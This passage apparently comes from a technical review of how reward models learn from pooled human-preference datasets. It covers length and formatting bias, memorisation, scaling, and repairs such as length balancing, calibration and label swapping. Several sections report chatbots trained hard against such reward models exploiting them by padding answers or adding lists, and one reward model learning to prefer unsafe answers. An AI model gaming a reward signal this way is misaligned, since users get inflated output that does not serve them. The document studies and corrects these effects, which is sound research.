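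Rewriting a response twice only works if the editor makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. Length probably fails this condition, because shortening an answer can delete facts that a later rewrite can't restore. The method may therefore measure the effect of wordiness and miss the effect of information. To separate the two, researchers could make two equally long expansions of an answer, one that adds only padding and one that adds relevant facts. If P's and Q's labellers reacted in opposite ways to the added facts but not to the padding, their disagreement would be about content.

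Comparing two answers from the same chatbot removes differences in ability and habit between chatbots. In PRISM, the effect of length was about a third as large in such pairs. The effect of relevance fell by a similar proportion, from 3.69 points to 1.12, and so did the penalty for refusal language, from 2.14 to 0.81. Something more general may have shrunk all three, such as people giving closer ratings to two answers from one chatbot, so the smaller length effect does not show that the other two thirds came from differences between chatbots. The direction of each effect stayed the same and is more dependable than the change in its size.

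## What does a reward model learn from pooled datasets, and which repairs help?

A reward model gives each answer a single score. If two sources conflict over a feature and the text doesn't show which source a pair came from, the best-fitting model predicts the average of their win rates, weighted by number of pairs. Suppose answers with lists win 70% of the time in one source and 30% in another. If each source supplies half the pairs, the average is 50%, and a list adds nothing to an answer's score. If the first source supplies 80% of the pairs, the average is 62%, and a list raises the score by 0.49 log-odds.

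That second model would always score an answer with a list higher than an otherwise equal answer without one. It would match 70% of the larger source's labels and 30% of the smaller one's. A chatbot trained hard to raise that score would use lists whenever it could, even though 38% of all the labels favored the answer without a list.

The size of a source is a poor guide to its influence, because a pair says nothing about lists if both answers have one or neither does. The first source's weight in the average is

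w = n₁m₁ / (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂)

where n is the number of pairs in a source and m is the share in which only one answer has the feature. Suppose the first source has 5,000 pairs, 80% of which differ in list use, and the second has 95,000 pairs, 2% of which do. The first source is 5% of the pool but supplies 68% of the pairs that bear on lists. The pooled model would predict a 57% win rate for lists, on the side of the much smaller source.

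A reward model can avoid averaging preferences when the prompts show which one applies, as they did when one model learned both halves of HH-RLHF. But some reward models make little use of the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a dataset with human rankings. With the real prompts, the models chose the preferred answer 56% to 64% of the time. When the researchers replaced every prompt with "empty prompt", accuracy was 58% to 65%, and the models made the same choice as before in at least 88% of pairs. A model that barely uses the prompt can't learn that people like lists in assembly instructions but not in letters of condolence. These models had at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

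### A few hundred pairs can set a preference

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to bias a reward model toward a format. They began with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair in which either answer used the format. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models favoured an answer with the format over the same answer without it.

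| Added pairs, relative to the rest | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs, and 0.14% is at most about 100. The conditions were ideal for a strong effect, since no other pair contained the format and the test pairs were the same kind as the added ones. In an ordinary pair, differences in content would also affect the score, not just the list. Still, the result suggests that a small source can determine which style a reward model learns to prefer from a pool if the other sources rarely include pairs that differ in that style.

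Ordinary data can have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues left UltraFeedback's formatted pairs in, the reward model favoured bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, even though bold text is rare in UltraFeedback.

They also tested FsfairX, the reward model trained on RLHFlow's pool of 700,000 pairs from at least eight datasets. It favoured the bold version 95.5% of the time, although bold text appears in only about 2% of the pool's answers. Exclamation marks are slightly rarer in the pool's preferred answers than in its rejected ones (15.4% against 15.9%), and FsfairX favoured the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time. A reward model's preference can therefore be far more one-sided than the average difference in its training data. The test varies only the format, whereas the training pairs also differ in many other ways.

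### How much of the reward comes from length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots against reward models for three preference datasets, using models with seven billion parameters. The gain in reward score among outputs of similar length was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. Most of the rest came from writing longer answers. The Stack Exchange figure may understate how much that reward model favors length, because the chatbot's answers were already close to the maximum length.

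Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the lowest length agreement rate, 55.7%, but its reward model relied on length the most. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack Exchange. A reward model can evidently learn a strong preference for length from labels that only weakly favor it.

Singhal and colleagues argue that the model learns almost nothing from most pairs and learns mainly from a small number of easy ones, in which length often predicts the winner. The model's confident errors fit this explanation, since they usually favoured the longer answer.

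They then replaced the reward model with a formula that knows only the length of an answer:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Simulated judges compared the resulting chatbots with the starting model. Chatbots trained with the length formula had win rates of 56% on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD, against 58%, 58% and 63% for those trained with the learned reward models. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain these results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave win rates of only 48%, 57% and 52%. Training also penalised drifting far from the starting model, which may have pushed the chatbots to add description instead of repetition.

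### What reward models memorise

A reward model can predict a label correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it saw that pair during training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same small model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, and again on 25 subsets of Community Alignment. Each subset left out some participants, so every pair was in the training data of 20 models and new to the other five. For each pair,

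memorisation = average probability of the correct label if seen − average probability if unseen

If models trained on a pair gave its label a probability of 90% and models not trained on it gave 30%, the pair's memorisation is 0.6. Such pairs were rare, and the models predicted most labels well whether or not they had been trained on the pair.

To find out which pairs the models had to memorise, Verhoeven and colleagues described every answer by 84 features, including its complexity, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added information about the participants and, in PRISM, about which chatbot wrote each answer. A small neural network predicted each pair's results from the differences between its two answers. In PRISM, it explained 56% of the variation in performance on seen pairs and 52% on unseen pairs. In Community Alignment, it explained 63% on seen pairs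 and 38% on unseen pairs.

The strength of people's preferences was one of the best predictors of what the models memorised. A strong preference for one answer made models much more confident about pairs they had seen, but helped much less on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memory, because memorising subtle or controversial cases would be more useful. Part of the result is built into PRISM, where the training formula included the size of the preference, but the pattern also appeared in the Community Alignment models, which never received that information.

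The reward models also memorised how the researchers had built each dataset. In PRISM, their scores depended heavily on which chatbot had written the answer. They were never given the chatbot's name, so they must have recognised its style. They consistently scored some chatbots higher, broadly in line with people's average ratings. When a participant rejected an answer from a usually popular chatbot, the models predicted that choice badly if the pair was new to them, but only moderately worse than usual if they had seen it before.

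In Community Alignment, where all the answers come from one chatbot, the notable difference was between participants. The models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that this group did not differ from other participants in English proficiency or topics. But nearly everyone in the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, added to reach people with less education. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data can't show which of them the models were detecting, or whether the group has different tastes.

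On unseen pairs, the models defaulted to simple rules, favouring answers that were longer, more complex or more compliant. They had to memorise pairs that broke these rules. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word, and pairs in which people preferred a refusal also tended to need memorising.

These results are associations, and the estimates for unseen pairs are noisy because each is based on five models. The main models had one billion parameters, but a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

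Verhoeven and colleagues trained on each dataset separately, so their evidence about pools is indirect. If a model can recognise a chatbot's style, it can probably also recognise a source, since sources differ in their prompts, answer lengths and formatting. It could then apply each source's preferences to pairs from that source and score well on a test set drawn from the same pool. On a new kind of prompt, it might have to rely mostly on length. UltraFeedback's pooling experiment fits this explanation, because adding three datasets improved accuracy on those datasets and hardly changed it on a fourth. A fairer test would hold out a whole source, just as Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole chatbots.

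### Does the reliance on length fade with scale?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied this question with 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the model's choices were associated with the longer answer and compared this with the same figure for people's votes. Their measure, the phi coefficient, is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If the two answers appear in random order,

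φ = 2 × (share of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen) − 1

so choosing the longer answer 60% of the time gives 0.2.

The association generally weakened with more data and with larger models, but it stayed above the level in the human votes. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won and 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model therefore learned almost at once that longer answers usually win, and its later improvement came mostly from the exceptions. Because each further gain requires multiplying the data, a typical pool of 100,000 pairs may leave most of the exceptions unlearned.

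As the models relied less on length, more training reduced their errors on tests with deliberately flawed answers, but not on Chatbot Arena's votes or GPT-4's labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were becoming more neutral about style while voters and GPT-4 still rewarded it. When the researchers added length and formatting to the predictions, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the seven-billion one on Chatbot Arena's votes, though it stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. Scale may therefore reduce a bias learned from one source and so increase disagreement with another.

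### Repairs for conflicts over style

Developers can change the training pairs, the training method or the finished scores. Singhal and colleagues compared two changes to the pairs. Length balancing discards pairs until length no longer predicts the label. Random pairing adds pairs in which an answer to the right prompt, even one that people had rejected, is labeled better than a good answer to some other prompt, so the model has to use the prompt to rank them correctly. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the correlation between score and length.

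| Source | Ordinary training | Length balancing | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack Exchange | 70%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but the WebGPT model was then barely better than chance. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because longer answers still win more often in the test pairs and the balanced model no longer gains accuracy by favoring them. It also had fewer training pairs. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, so training on equal numbers of longer and shorter winners doesn't guarantee a model free of length bias.

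The effect on chatbots was just as uneven. The chatbot trained with the balanced Stack Exchange reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and they won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training. The chatbot trained with the balanced RLCD reward model also wrote shorter answers, but they won only 44%. Random pairing improved the reward models on two sources, but the RLCD chatbot trained with such a model wrote longer answers than the one from ordinary training.

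Balancing a pool as a whole can miss a conflict between its sources. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time in one source and 30% in another of equal size, the pool may already be balanced, and balancing it would discard almost nothing. A reward model that can distinguish the sources could still learn each source's length preference. Balancing each source separately avoids this.

A cruder option is to drop the pairs with the largest differences in length. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang and colleagues removed every SHP pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. They trained a chatbot directly on the remaining pairs, without a separate reward model. Its average answer fell from 108.8 words to 56.6, while its accuracy at identifying preferred comments fell by only 0.11%. The experiment doesn't show whether readers preferred the shorter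 answers.

Deleting formatted pairs worked less well in *From Lists to Emojis*, where it removed 57% of the training pairs and the reward model became worse at unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a quality score and a format score, and the sum of the two has to predict the label. Training penalises any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or the number of list items, so the preference for these features goes into the format score. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, after the researchers removed pairs that formatting could decide.

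| Method | Favours bold text | Favours lists | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Delete formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate format score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Both repairs nearly eliminated the preference for formatting, but only the separate score did so without a loss elsewhere. Bold text is rare, so many training batches contain none and the correlation can't be calculated for them. The method worked well only after Zhang and colleagues reordered the data and skipped the penalty for batches without the format.

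Cai and colleagues propose response-conditioned training, which teaches the model to treat length as something a user can ask for. It compares the same answer under two prompts, one of which adds a length limit. If people preferred a 150-word answer, the added limit might be 100 words, and the model learns to score the answer lower with the limit because the answer exceeds it. If people rejected an answer, the added limit is one the answer meets, and the model learns to score it higher with the limit. The answer is identical in each comparison, so its length alone can't explain the difference in score.

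Cai and colleagues tested this on pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 72.4% for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The method needs both kinds of comparison; with only one, accuracy was 52.1% or 58.5%, apparently because the model learned to lower the score at any mention of length, or to raise it. A chatbot trained against one of the repaired reward models wrote answers less than half as long as one trained against the ordinary version, and its answers beat the starting model's in 49% of comparisons instead of 40%. The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs. Unlike balancing, it still lets the model reward a long answer when someone requests one.

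If the reward model already exists, a developer can correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a quality term and a length term. (They are not the team behind RSI Arena.) They estimate the length term from the average score of answers of about the same length, then subtract it:

corrected gap = (score of A − score of B) − (average score at A's length − average score at B's length)

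Suppose a 400-word answer scores 0.4 points higher than a 200-word one. If 400-word answers score 0.6 points more than 200-word ones on average, subtracting that difference leaves a gap of −0.2, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The method needs no labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models, calibrating for length raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.11 points on average and lowered it by about one point in the worst case. A similar correction for headings, lists and bold text added a little under two points. The length calibration assumes that longer answers are no better on average, so it over-adjusts when they are. For those cases, Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated length term.

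Of these repairs, only calibration has been tested on a reward model trained on a real multi-source pool, FsfairX. Huang and colleagues used FsfairX's scores to train a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B. Calibration raised the chatbot's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.8% to 51.4% and cut its average answer from 2,404 characters to 1,867. A fixed penalty per character did nearly as well, with a win rate of 50.0%. Both corrections treat the pool as having a single length preference, so they can remove the average preference but can't recover what the labellers in each source wanted.

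The other teams, and Wang and colleagues in their experiments on scale, trained on one dataset at a time. None of them pooled sources known to have opposite preferences and then checked the repaired model against each source, the test developers would most like to see.

### When someone has to choose

Style repairs don't resolve conflicts over substance. Suppose labellers in one source choose refusals and labellers in another reject them when both answers are equally long. Balancing length won't reduce this disagreement.

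Wang and colleagues provide a possible example from a real pool. They trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on two single datasets and on a pool of about 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, then tested them while controlling for length and formatting. Two of the tests concern safety.

| Training data | Correct exam answers (MMLU-Pro) | Harmlessness (RMB) | Safety (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 70.2% | 69.4% | 92.0% |
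| UltraFeedback | 72.4% | 69.6% | 93.5% |
| RLHFlow pool | 79.0% | 60.5% | 92.1% |

The reward model trained on the pooled data scored highest on exam answers but lowest on harmlessness in RMB, one of the two safety tests. Training first on 15 million forum pairs didn't help, as the harmlessness score was then 60.0%. Conflicting labels within the pool could explain the low score. But the other safety test shows no such drop, so the pool's labels may instead reflect a different standard of harmlessness from RMB's. In either case, length and formatting are unlikely to be the cause.

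One repair is to swap some of the preference labels. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena, whose voters dislike refusals, and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then found the pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a request and the other complied, and swapped the labels. After 1,000 swaps, accuracy rose to 46.2%, and performance on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original margin of error.

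This repair swaps labels only on the pairs that express the unwanted preference, whereas dropping LMArena from a pool would also discard its evidence about everything else. But the new labels record the researchers' judgement instead of the voters'. Overriding the voters is easy to defend for instructions on committing a crime and harder for sexual fiction between adults. Swapping labels also affects evaluation. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ranking with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 rating points.

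Movva and colleagues tested this only on LMArena. They warn that mixing datasets with opposite preferences may cancel those preferences out or affect the chatbot in unexpected ways. In a pooled dataset, the swapped pairs would also have to outweigh any similar labels from other sources.

The alternative is to keep the preferences apart. Movva and colleagues did this for individual annotators in Community Alignment, with a regression in which the effect of a feature depends on the person:

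log-odds that A wins = α + βₐz + γ × length difference

z is how much more of the feature answer A has, and βₐ is annotator a's own weight for it. They estimated a general weight from the annotators who had contributed least, then adjusted it for each of the others using up to 16 of that person's conversations. Adjusting the weight for a single feature, paragraphs over lists, improved predictions of the person's other choices slightly, by up to 1.1%. They limited the method to layout because adapting to each user's politics could create echo chambers.

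The same equation could have one weight per source instead of one per annotator. A pooled model would then share what the sources agree on, such as a preference for direct answers, and keep separate weights for jokes or refusals. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each source. This would prevent any averaging across sources, but each model would have less data and lose the wider coverage that is one reason to pool datasets.

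With either design, someone still has to decide which weight or model to use to score the answer to a new user's prompt, because that prompt doesn't come from HH-RLHF or LMArena. The developer can leave that choice to the user for layout, but the user's preference isn't enough to settle it when a request could hurt someone else.
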